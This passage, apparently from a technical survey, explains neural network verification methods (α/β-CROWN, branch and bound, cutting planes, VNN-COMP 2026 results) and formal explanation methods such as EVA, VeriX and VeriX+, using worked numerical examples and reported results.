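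The inner ranges also depend on slopes, which α-CROWN can optimise too. In the previous section's network with two hidden layers, interval arithmetic put q1 in [−36, 28]. With that range, the best slope gives a lower bound of −40.7 on the output. Choosing a slope to tighten the upper limit of q1 lowers that limit from 28 to 24.5. The upper line for q1 then fits more closely, and the lower bound on the output rises to −36.75, compared with an exact minimum of −33.

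Earlier complete verifiers usually passed the relaxed network to a linear programming (LP) solver, which finds the best bound that a given set of ranges allows. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that the slopes correspond to variables of the LP's dual problem. With the same ranges, the best slopes therefore give the same bound as the LP, −40.7 in this example. α-CROWN also optimises the ranges, so it can find a tighter bound than an LP whose ranges are fixed. Unlike LP solvers, it runs well on graphics processors (GPUs).

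### Where no slope helps

Consider another margin, with both inputs in [−1, 1]:

g = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The two units' outputs never add up to more than 2, so the true minimum is 0.5. Both ReLUs have negative coefficients and need upper lines, which have no slope to adjust. Each unit receives values in [−2, 2], so its upper line is 0.5·z + 1, and

g ≥ 2.5 − (0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1) − (0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1) = 0.5 − x1

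The minimum of this bound is −0.5, which proves nothing.

No method that relaxes each unit separately can do better. At the point (1, 0), both units receive 1 and output 1, but the relaxation allows each to output as much as 1.5. If both did, the margin would be −0.5. Ruling this out requires considering the two units together.

Salman and colleagues measured the effect of this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They put the fast methods of the time into a common framework and used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that any method in it could reach. Even these bounds left much of the gap between the perturbations that verifiers could certify and those that attacks could exploit, so better slopes alone would not close it.

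### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes relaxation error by splitting an unstable neuron into two cases. In one, its incoming value is negative and it outputs 0, and in the other, it passes the value unchanged. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The verifier bounds each case, drops those with a positive bound and splits the rest again. If it finds a point with a negative margin, the claim is false and the search ends.

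For the two-input margin, the search goes as follows.

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Minimum of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
| x1 + x2 < 0 | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 < 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |

The case where x1 + x2 is negative needs no further work. The other case needs a second split, after which both halves have a minimum of 0.5. These three cases cover the whole box, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere.

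The number of cases can double with every split, so a network with 50 unstable neurons could need 2^50 cases. In practice, many cases are settled after only a few splits, and GPUs can bound large batches of them at once. Xu and colleagues reported that their verifier was about 30 times faster than basic branch and bound with an LP solver, and up to three times faster than the best complete verifiers of the time. Verifiers can also split the range of an input instead of a neuron. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs but poorly for images, where halving the range of one pixel changes little.

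The choice of which neuron to split affects how large the search becomes, and the neuron with the widest range is not always the best choice. Li, Song and Li (2026) give an example in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. Neuron A has the wider range, [−2, 18], while neuron B has [−4, 4]. The linear bound reaches its minimum at a point where A's input is 8 and B's is 0. At that point, the upper line for A is 1.0 above A's true output, and the upper line for B is 2.0 above B's. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much error where the proof is failing.

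Their method finds this point from the signs of the linear bound's coefficients, which the verifier has already computed. If the real network misclassifies the point, the point is a counterexample. If not, the method scores each neuron by its relaxation error at that point and by how strongly the neuron affects the bound. In the two-input example, the formula gives the point (1, −1), where the upper line for x1 + x2 is off by 1 and the line for x1 − x2 is exact, so the method would split x1 + x2 first, as in the table. Li and colleagues built this into α,β-CROWN and report smaller searches and shorter running times on image classifiers.

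Sometimes the verifier can avoid splitting by discarding parts of the domain. α,β-CROWN gained such a step, called Clip-and-Verify, in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In the two-input example, the first bound, 0.5 − x1, is already positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so only x1 in [0.5, 1] remains to be checked. There both units receive values in [−0.5, 2], their upper lines become 0.8·z + 0.4, and the bound becomes 1.7 − 1.6·x1. Its minimum is 0.1, which completes the proof without splitting. The α,β-CROWN team reports that clipping cut the problem size and total running time by over half on one family of control problems.

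### Carrying the split into the bound

A split makes one neuron linear and also restricts the inputs, but plain CROWN ignores that restriction when it minimises over the box. In the earlier example, g(z) = ReLU(z) − z on [−1, 0.9], we can split on the sign of z. When z is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is −z. Minimising −z over the whole range still gives −0.9, at z = 0.9, which is outside the negative case.

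Here z is the input itself, so the verifier could shorten the range to [−1, 0]. In a real network z depends on many inputs, and the condition z < 0 cuts through the box at an angle. The remaining region is not a box, so the simple formula for the minimum does not apply.

β-CROWN, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2021, keeps the box and adds a multiplier β for each split. When z is negative, β·z cannot be positive for any β ≥ 0, so adding it to a lower bound gives another valid lower bound:

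g(z) ≥ −z + β·z = (β − 1)·z

With β = 1 this is 0, the best possible result. In the opposite case, where z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts β·z instead. In a deep network, backward substitution adds β to the coefficient on a split neuron's incoming value, or subtracts it, then continues to the inputs as usual. The verifier tunes the multipliers with the same kind of gradient steps it uses for the slopes.

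Even with multipliers, further splitting can be necessary. In the two-input example, the bound for x1 + x2 ≥ 0 reaches −0.5 at (1, 1), which satisfies the condition. Any positive β would only lower the bound, so the second split is still needed.

The multipliers do help with contradictory branches. Suppose two neurons receive x and x − 1, and a branch assumes that the first value is negative and the second is not. No x satisfies both conditions. *Fast and Complete* points out that branch and bound with plain linear bounds can get stuck on such a branch, because the bound may still be negative after every neuron has been split. Xu and colleagues therefore call an LP solver when they need to check whether a branch is possible. With multipliers, the verifier can add β·x and subtract β·(x − 1), which raises the lower bound by exactly β. Since β can be arbitrarily large, the bound can grow without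 limit, which proves that the branch is empty.

### Cutting planes and relaxing neurons together

A cutting plane is an inequality that the real network satisfies but the relaxation does not enforce. If p1 and p2 are the outputs of the units in the two-input margin, then p1 + p2 ≤ 2 is a cutting plane, because it rules out the impossible combination p1 = p2 = 1.5. Since p1 + p2 − 2 is never positive, adding it to the margin gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 without splitting.

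α,β-CROWN uses multipliers for cutting planes too, through a component called GCP-CROWN. Another component, BICCOS, derives them from branches it has already settled. Let s1 and s2 be 1 if the corresponding neuron is active and 0 if it is not. If the verifier has certified the case where the first is active and the second is not, any counterexample must satisfy s1 − s2 ≤ 0. It can then use this inequality elsewhere in the search. Such a cut only excludes places where a counterexample cannot be, so it is safe for deciding the query even though some ordinary points violate it.

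Cuts that involve several neurons avoid the limit that Salman and colleagues studied, but they have another. Mao, Zhang and Vechev later proved that, for any fixed number of neurons and layers, even the tightest joint relaxation gives inexact bounds for some networks. They also found that exact bounds can be recovered by adding a polynomial number of suitable neurons to the network without changing the function it computes, or by dividing the input region into parts. If neurons are relaxed separately, adding neurons doesn't help and dividing the input region takes more parts. Complete verifiers therefore still depend on splitting, and use tighter relaxations to split less.

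### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on a shared set of queries, using cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored zero. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

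α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also had the top score, sometimes shared, on all six benchmarks in the second track.

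## EVA and its forerunners: scoring inputs by certified bounds

The first explanation methods built on certified bounds scored each input to show which ones mattered most, but did not look for free sets. A low score does not prove that an input is irrelevant, even though the bounds behind it are proven.

### How far one word can move

One simple score for an input is its certified radius, the largest distance it can move in any direction, with every other input fixed, while the bounds still prove that the decision does not change. A small radius suggests that the decision is sensitive to that input.

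*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) computes such radii for recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry information forward. Each "input" is a whole step, such as the vector for a word. LSTMs multiply pairs of varying quantities, so POPQORN bounds each product between two planes. It then substitutes these bounds backwards to the inputs, as CROWN does, and finds the radius by binary search.

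In one experiment, a network recognised digits from a sequence of pen movements. Later points tended to have larger radii than earlier ones, which Ko and colleagues attribute to a point's position affecting only the points after it. Another network sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. These examples match human intuition, but they only illustrate the method and do not test it.

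A certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius, so a loose bound can make it small. When every step of a 14-step recurrent network could vary, the certified Euclidean radius averaged 0.05, while an attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.93. Certifying 1,000 samples for 14-step LSTMs took a day on 16 GPUs. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) reports that a later method, Cert-RNN, gave tighter bounds and ran at least 19 times faster.

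In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for transformers and tested whether its radii can be used to identify important words. Their method passes bounds forward through the attention layers and backward through the rest. On small models trained on Yelp reviews, this gave almost the same average radius as passing bounds backward through every layer (0.946 against 0.947), and took 26 seconds instead of 140.

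For the word test, they took 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which people have rated words from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). They compared the words in each sentence by radius relative to the length of the word's vector, and picked the word with the smallest value as the most important and the word with the largest as the least important. The table gives the average distance of the chosen words' ratings from 2 (neutral).

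| Words chosen by | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Distance to the nearest word that flips the decision | 0.45 | 0.24 |

Certified radii did best at both ends. However, the test compares the chosen words with people's ratings, not with the words the network relies on. If the network relied on a neutral word, a method that correctly picked that word would score lower.

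The test also used a single-layer transformer, where the bounds are tightest. On Yelp, the average certified radius with one layer was 48% of the distance to the nearest word that flips the decision, but only 7% with three layers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) tests a newer verifier on up to six layers, but still changes only one word at a time.

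Even an exact radius covers changes to only one input at a time. In the three-input example network, the decision at (0, 0, 0) stays the same under any change to x1 alone, any change to x2 alone of less than 4.4, and any change to x3 alone of less than 2.2. But changing all three inputs by 1 can flip the decision.

In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) scored each word by multiplying its coefficients in the linear bound by its vector. This method can miss an input that matters. In the example network, x2 matters, but its coefficient in the whole-box bound is 0.

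### EVA's score

Many explanation methods estimate an input's importance by erasing it, usually by replacing it with a fixed value. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, pointed out that this introduces a bias. If erasing a pixel means turning it black, dark pixels barely change, so a dark dog can seem unimportant. They proposed instead that a set of inputs is important if a small adversarial change to it can flip the decision. They searched for such changes with attacks because they considered verifiers too slow and their bounds often too loose.

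If an attack or sampling finds no counterexample, one may still exist. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, note that an image cut into 64 segments has more than 10^19 combinations of segments to hide. Their method, EVA (Explaining using Verified Perturbation Analysis), uses bounds that hold for every point in the perturbation domain.

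EVA starts with all inputs free to vary and measures how much it helps to fix a group of them. Fel and colleagues define the "adversarial overlap" as the largest amount by which a rival's score can exceed the predicted class's score within the domain. This is the lowest margin with its sign reversed. If L is a certified lower bound on the lowest margin, the score of a group u is

score(u) = L(u fixed, the rest vary) − L(all vary)

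In the example network, linear bounds give L = −0.3 when every input varies over [−1, 1]. Fixing x1 or x3 raises L to 0.7, and fixing x2 raises it to 0.2, so x1 and x3 score 1.0 and x2 scores 0.5. Input x1 ties for most important here, although its radius made it the least important, because the radius reflects only the effect of varying x1 alone, while EVA's score reflects what x1 adds when the other inputs vary too.

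Fel and colleagues write the bound as a rival class's highest possible score minus the predicted class's lowest possible score, which can be looser than bounding the difference between the two scores directly.

For images, they score the cells of a 12 × 12 grid instead of single pixels. This takes one bound with the whole image free and one for each of the 144 cells, and the cell bounds can be computed in parallel.

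EVA can also explain why the network did not choose a specific other class. It then considers only that class, and scores increases and decreases in pixel values separately. For a handwritten 4, the picture shows where adding or removing ink would bring the image closer to a 9.

### Sampling part of a large network

End-to-end bounds did not scale to large image classifiers, so Fel and colleagues made a hybrid version. It runs randomly chosen points of the domain through the first part of the network and records the lowest and highest value of each neuron at an intermediate layer. It then treats these ranges as if they covered the whole domain and bounds the rest of the network as usual.

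Sampled ranges are usually too narrow, because random points rarely reach the extremes. Suppose we sample three inputs to the example network: (−0.6, 0.2, −0.5), (0.8, −0.4, 0.3) and (−0.2, 0.5, −0.6). The values entering the two ReLU units then range over [0.5, 1.6] and [−0.7, 1.1]. Interval propagation from these ranges gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 1.1 + 1.2 = 0.6 on the margin. The decision flips at (−1, 1, −1), so this positive bound does not prove that the whole box is safe.

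Taking more samples would soon fix this in a network with three inputs, but not in one with thousands. A sum of 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] can reach 10,000, yet it almost always falls within 200 of zero.

Fel and colleagues used the hybrid on VGG-16, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and sampled up to its penultimate layer. They therefore bounded little more than the final weighted sum.

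### How the rankings performed

Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods on VGG-16 and two smaller networks. One was a five-layer network for MNIST (handwritten digits), and the other was a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs). They used four measures:

- **Deletion** replaces pixels with random values, most important first, and averages the predicted class's score along the way. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly.
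- **Insertion** starts from random values and restores the pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes the score rise quickly.
- **μFidelity** takes random groups of a fifth of the inputs and correlates their total importance with the fall in the class's score when random values replace them.
- **Robustness-S_r**, from Hsieh and colleagues, is the size of the smallest change that flips the decision when only the top-ranked inputs may change, averaged over different numbers of inputs.

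The main competing method was Greedy-AS, which Hsieh and colleagues designed to do well on the robustness measure. Fel and colleagues report that it can run over 50,000 attacks to produce one explanation.

| Dataset | Measure | EVA | Greedy-AS | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.260 | 0.185 |
| | Insertion (higher) | 0.736 | 0.497 | 0.633 |
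| | μFidelity (higher) | 0.428 | 0.110 | 0.378 |
| | Robustness-S_r (lower) | 0.069 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deletion | 0.164 | 0.205 | 0.171 |
| | Insertion | 0.290 | 0.264 | 0.326 |
| | μFidelity | 0.352 | −0.003 | 0.157 |
| | Robustness-S_r | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| ImageNet (hybrid) | Deletion | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.051 |
| | Insertion | 0.289 | 0.047 | 0.285 |
| | μFidelity | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.154 |
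| | Robustness-S_r | 0.758 | 0.612 | 0.769 |

EVA did best where it could bound the whole network, especially on MNIST. On ImageNet it scored best only on insertion. Fel and colleagues say it came second on μFidelity there, but by their figures it came third. Greedy-AS scored best in every robustness comparison, partly because the robustness measure uses the same attack as Greedy-AS. Yin and colleagues had similarly found that, for text classifiers, an explanation method's apparent quality depends heavily on the measure.

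EVA was about 260 times faster than Greedy-AS on MNIST and 360 times faster on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, EVA took 6,454 seconds to produce 100 explanations. For Greedy-AS, the paper gives 18,005 seconds in one table and 180,056 in another, so EVA was either about 3 or about 28 times faster. A plain gradient method took 0.36 seconds and came close to EVA on robustness, scoring 0.769 against EVA's 0.758.

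To test whether EVA's results came from its certified bounds, Fel and colleagues also estimated the overlap by sampling alone. On MNIST, EVA beat this version on every measure except robustness. On CIFAR-10, where EVA used looser bounds, the sampled version was better on both μFidelity (0.397 against 0.352) and robustness (0.022 against 0.025, where lower is better). EVA was still 11 to 15 times faster, so speed is the more consistent advantage of the bounds.

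### Why a low score does not show irrelevance

EVA's scores depend on the bounding method as well as the network. On MNIST, changing from intervals to the tightest available combination of bounds raised μFidelity from 0.222 to 0.428. Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds give better explanations, but forward bounds, which were tighter than intervals, did slightly worse than intervals on all four measures.

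Different bounds can even reverse the ranking. These are the scores for the example network, calculated from the minimum margins in the CROWN section:

| Input | Exact minima | Linear, recomputed | Linear, whole-box bound reused | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| x3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Using intervals moves x1 from joint first to last in the ranking and x2 from last to joint first, because the interval score is too low for x1 and too high for x2. The score is the difference between two certified bounds, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

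Exact minima would not solve the problem, because inputs can substitute for each other. For example, a ReLU network can compute the margin 1 − 2·max(x1, x2). Suppose the point is (0, 0) and each input can vary over [−1, 1]. The lowest margin is −1 when both inputs vary, and it is still −1 when we fix either one at 0, because the other can reach 1. Both inputs therefore score 0, even though each can flip the decision alone and so belongs to every minimal explanation.

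### What EVA guarantees

Some of the bounds EVA computes can serve as certificates. If L is positive when u is fixed, the other inputs form a free set. In the example network, this happens whichever input we fix. The bounds certify this only if they are sound and cover the whole network, which excludes the hybrid version.

The score discards this information. Rises in L from −0.3 to 0.7 and from −5 to −4 both score 1.0, but only the first certifies anything. On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to move by 0.5, even the tightest bounds gave an average L of −1.55 when all inputs varied. For an image with that value, a single cell would need a score above 1.55 to yield a certificate. Fel and colleagues report rankings but do not report free sets.

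One theorem shows that EVA ranks the inputs changed by the nearest adversarial example ahead of all others. The proof assumes that there is only one nearest adversarial example, that the domain extends exactly as far as that example, and that EVA uses the exact overlap. The experiments used relaxed bounds and the same ε for every image in a dataset, so the theorem does not cover the rankings tested. Another theorem limits how much the scores can differ between nearby points, and its proof also uses the exact overlap.

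In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) object that hybrids of formal and statistical methods, such as EVA, "often fail to preserve the mathematical properties of the explanation". Mélanie Ducoffe is an author of both the FAME and EVA papers. The objection clearly applies to the ImageNet version of EVA, which Fel and colleagues say "sacrifices theoretical guarantees". They still describe EVA, in the caption to results that include ImageNet, as the only method guaranteed to have searched the whole set of perturbations.

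That claim about coverage is justified for the smaller networks, because the bounds hold at every point of the domain. But showing that the low-scoring inputs form a free set requires a separate proof. A ranking can still suggest which inputs to test first, and VeriX uses scores this way.

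## VeriX and VeriX+: freeing inputs one query at a time

VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) certifies a free set by querying a verifier about each input in turn. It uses the deletion procedure that Ignatiev and colleagues ran on very small networks, but keeps every free input within ε of its original value.

### The deletion algorithm

Start with an empty free set and go through the inputs in some order.

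1. Let the next input vary together with everything already in the free set, and hold the rest at their original values.
2. Query the verifier: can the decision change?
3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, add the input to the free set. Otherwise fix the input permanently, as part of the explanation.

In the example network with ranges of [−1, 1], any two inputs can vary together but not all three, so the algorithm always returns the input it tests last. If it tests them in the order x1, x2, x3, the lowest margins in the three queries are 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3, so the explanation is {x3}.

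The result is an explanation as long as the verifier is sound, because each proof covers the whole free set at that stage. If the verifier is also complete, the explanation is minimal. Suppose input i fails its query when the free set is F, so that i cannot be freed together with F. The final free set contains F, and every subset of a free set is free, so i cannot be added to the final free set either. One pass over the inputs is therefore enough.

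A complete verifier also returns a counterexample for each fixed input. For a handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues use these counterexamples to mark which fixed pixels help rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2.

VeriX also fixes any input whose query takes more than 300 seconds. FaVeX, covered in the next section, deals with such unanswered queries. To test how much completeness matters, Wu and colleagues replaced the complete verifier Marabou with DeepPoly's linear bounds. On MNIST, with ε at 5% of the pixel range, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 of the 784 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, with ε at only 0.5%, the average explanation grew from 357 to 385 pixels and the time hardly changed. Linear bounds lose little precision over such a small domain, so they settle most of the queries that Marabou can settle.

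With linear bounds, VeriX can also handle much larger networks. Using DeepPoly with ε at 3%, it explained decisions of networks with about 51,000 and 106,000 ReLU units. VeriX makes one query per pixel, so an explanation took about half an hour on the smaller network, at 2.3 seconds per query, and two and a half hours on the larger, at 8.5 seconds per query.

### Choosing the order

In other networks, the order can also change the size of the explanation. Consider the margin

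h = 2.5 + 2·x1 + x2 + x3

at (0, 0, 0), again with ranges of [−1, 1]. Freeing x1 lowers the margin by 2, and freeing x2 or x3 lowers it by 1. If we test x1 first, it becomes free, but the remaining 0.5 is too little to free anything else, and the explanation is {x2, x3}. If we test x2 and x3 first, both become free and the explanation is {x1}. Both explanations are minimal, but one is twice as large. So it usually pays to start with the inputs that matter least.

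VeriX estimates each pixel's sensitivity by changing that pixel alone and recording how far the predicted class's score falls. For the GTSRB traffic signs, it sets the pixel to 0. MNIST backgrounds are already 0, so there it reverses the pixel, turning black into white. It then tests pixels from least to most sensitive. On MNIST, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, against 294 for random orders. On GTSRB the reduction was smaller, with 357 pixels against 384.

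Turning a pixel from black to white is a much larger change than the 5% that the certificate allows. VeriX+, from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, ranks pixels using the actual perturbation domain. For each pixel, it lets that pixel alone vary by ε and computes a certified lower bound on the predicted class's score. Pixels with the highest bounds go first. (EVA does the reverse: it frees everything and fixes one group at a time.)

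The bounds can come from intervals or from CROWN. As with EVA's scores, this choice can change the order of the inputs. In the example network, recomputed linear bounds on the margin put x2 first, while interval bounds put it last. Wu and colleagues used auto_LiRPA for convolutional networks. For fully connected networks, they chose another package, whose interval bounds were tighter and led to smaller explanations.

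Marabou still supplies every proof. A loose bound in the ranking can therefore make an explanation larger, but cannot make it false.

Even exact single-input bounds can give a poor order, because they ignore how inputs interact. Suppose the margin is

1 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1) − 0.2·ReLU(x2) − 0.2·ReLU(x3)

with the same point and ranges. Varying x1 alone has no effect, so x1 goes first and becomes free. After that neither x2 nor x3 can join it, and the explanation is {x2, x3}. Testing x1 last would have given {x1}. Boumazouza and colleagues see a circularity in the whole approach: a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their own system, FAME, does without an order.

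### Testing many inputs at once

When inputs are tested in a good order, most early queries succeed and most late ones fail, so testing them one at a time wastes queries. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) proposed repeated binary searches, each of which finds the next input that must stay fixed, so an image with hundreds of such pixels requires hundreds of searches.

VeriX+ searches the list of inputs recursively, without starting over. It splits the list in half and queries whether the whole first half can join the free set. If so, it queries the second half, and splits that half only if the query fails. If the first half fails, VeriX+ searches inside it and then inside the second half. With a complete verifier, this returns the same explanation as testing the inputs one at a time in the same order.

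When the first half fails, QuickXplain, an algorithm Junker published in 2004, differs by querying the second half before searching inside the first. It frees the second half if it can, even though those inputs come later in the order.

Suppose there are eight inputs, and a set is free exactly when it leaves out certain inputs. The table shows how many queries each method makes.

| Inputs that must stay fixed | One at a time | Binary search | QuickXplain |
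|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| input 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| input 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| all eight | 8 | 11 | 14 |

Suppose there are eight inputs and only input 6 must stay fixed. Binary search frees 1–4, fails on 5–8 and then on 5–6, frees 5, fails on 6, and frees 7 and 8 separately. QuickXplain frees 1–4, fails on 5–6, frees 7–8 together, frees 5, and fails on 6.

For a 784-pixel image, the formulas that Wu and colleagues prove give a worst case of 1,295 queries for binary search and 1,566 for QuickXplain, both more than the simple method's 784. If every pixel can vary, binary search needs 2 queries and QuickXplain needs 10.

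QuickXplain can also find a smaller explanation when the order is bad. For the margin h above with the order x1, x2, x3, testing inputs one at a time takes three queries and binary search takes four, and both return {x2, x3}. QuickXplain fails to free x1 and x2 together, so it frees x3, then x2, and returns {x1} after five queries.

VeriX+ also saves time within each query. Proving that a ten-class decision cannot change takes nine solver calls, one for each other class, but if any call fails, the proof fails and the remaining calls are unnecessary. VeriX+ therefore starts with the highest-scoring of the other classes, since it is the most likely to overtake the predicted class.

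### What each change gained

Wu and colleagues tested six networks on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, with ε at 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other two. They used the first 100 test images, leaving out those where every pixel could vary at once. The table shows average sizes in pixels and average times in seconds. Each time column adds one change to the column on its left, except the last, which replaces binary search with QuickXplain.

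| Network | Size, VeriX order | Size, bound order | VeriX | Rivals ranked | Binary search | Bound order | QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 | 180 | 92 | 81 | 30 | 28 | 32 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 | 101 | 439 | 399 | 46 | 42 | 47 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529 | 334 | 615 | 488 | 234 | 150 | 196 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569 | 356 | 1,898 | 1,313 | 394 | 251 | 330 |
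| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 | 466 | 438 | 358 | 292 | 239 | 317 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 | 554 | 1,617 | 1,034 | 448 | 371 | 482 |

Binary search accounted for most of the speedup, and the bound-based order for nearly all the reduction in explanation size. QuickXplain removed less than one further pixel on average with that order, but it helped more with VeriX's order, cutting explanations for the GTSRB convolutional network from 569 to 506 pixels.

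Restarting the search adds many queries. On the GTSRB convolutional network, an earlier method by Izza and colleagues made 4,040 queries per explanation, compared with 559 for VeriX+ with QuickXplain. Part of that gap comes from the earlier method's sensitivity-based order, which also left more pixels fixed (479 compared with 275).

These six networks each have just 20 ReLU units, according to *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the VeriX+ paper. The convolutional layers have no activation function, so they are linear. Even on networks this small, the explanations are often large. On the convolutional network for CIFAR-10, more than half of an image's 1,024 pixels stay fixed, although the others may change by only 1%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet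 scale to large modern models.

The VeriX+ paper extends the method to small transformers. For film reviews of more than 500 tokens, VeriX+ needed to fix 15 tokens on average, compared with 20 for VeriX, while the vectors for the other tokens could move by up to 0.05. These averages exclude reviews whose explanations had 50 tokens or more, so they describe the easier cases.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

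VeriX also works when the output is a number. Each query then checks whether the output can change by more than a chosen tolerance δ. Wu, Wu and Barrett applied this to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline using 27 × 54 pixel images from a camera on the right wing.

The explanations traced the centreline and a more distant line, but also included dark areas at the bottom of the image. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network checks for the absence of a line there as well as its presence elsewhere. For a transformer on the same task with ε at 1%, VeriX+ cut the average explanation from 150 to 91 pixels and the time from 749 to 378 seconds.

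### Explanation size as a warning sign

Wrong predictions tend to have larger explanations. On the fully connected MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to spot errors from explanation size and the network's confidence. On data with equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, the classifier was right for 82% of MNIST images and 73% of traffic signs.

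Explanation size also helped to detect images that were not digits. Wu and colleagues gave the convolutional MNIST network traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs, cropped and converted to greyscale. A random traffic sign had a larger explanation than a random digit 98% of the time, and a random photograph did 93% of the time. Explanation size separated the groups better than confidence did, although Wu and colleagues present this as an illustration and not as a competitor to the best detectors.

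A likely reason is that these images lie closer to a decision boundary, so fewer pixels can vary before the decision changes. If so, a single certified radius for the whole image might give a similar warning in much less time than the 42 seconds an explanation took on this network. The experiments compare explanation size only with confidence, so they do not settle this.

Training also affects the size of explanations. After Wu and colleagues trained the fully connected network on adversarial examples, explanations for correct predictions shrank to 128 pixels. The share of correctly classified images in which every pixel could vary by 5% rose from 4% to 52%.

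### How the explanation changes with ε

For one handwritten 0, every pixel was irrelevant at ε = 1%. As ε grew, more pixels had to stay fixed, and the shape of the 0 became visible among them. Wu, Wu and Barrett combine these results into a colour map and let the user choose ε, because a small ε can make every input irrelevant and a large ε can leave almost none irrelevant.

A given set of inputs that is free at a large ε is also free at every smaller one. But deletion can return different sets at different ε, so a pixel that such a map shows as free at a large ε may be fixed at a smaller one. For the margin h with the order x1, x2, x3, input x2 is fixed at ε = 1.2 but free at ε = 1.3. At ε = 1.2, x1 becomes free and the explanation is {x2, x3}. At ε = 1.3, x1 alone can flip the decision, so it stays fixed, x2 becomes free and the explanation is {x1, x3}.

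The size of ε also limits what the pictures can show. In the VeriX+ paper, Wu and colleagues explain the central pixels of a handwritten 2 by noting that turning them from black to white could make it an 8. But the certificate for that image covers changes of at most 5%, which would turn black into a barely visible grey. A fixed pixel shows only that some faint pattern might flip the decision, not that the network detects a missing stroke.

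### Are these the changes people care about?

VeriX lets each free pixel vary independently by up to ε. The resulting box of inputs includes every coordinated change to those pixels within that limit, such as a faint shadow or a slight change in camera angle, but it also includes speckled patterns that no camera would produce. If even one of these patterns changes the network's prediction, VeriX keeps the pixel it is testing in the explanation.

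Realistic changes can also fall outside the certificate. A change in brightness, for example, affects the fixed pixels too, and the proof assumes that those keep their values. Wu, Wu and Barrett nevertheless suggest that their 5% explanations for the taxiing network cover modest changes, such as differences in brightness due to weather.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, object that pixels "often lack conceptual meaning" and use concepts instead. They represent each concept as a direction in the network's internal activations and look for a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when they erase the others. For some ship images, keeping only "harbour" is enough to preserve the prediction. These explanations are easier to read, but their guarantee is weaker. To avoid testing every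 combination of concepts, they assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They support this assumption with experiments, not a proof, and erasing one concept can disturb others.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) keeps the formal guarantee. It fixes conditions on the network's internal features and requires every input that meets them to receive the same class. This suits networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples, because people can inspect those examples.

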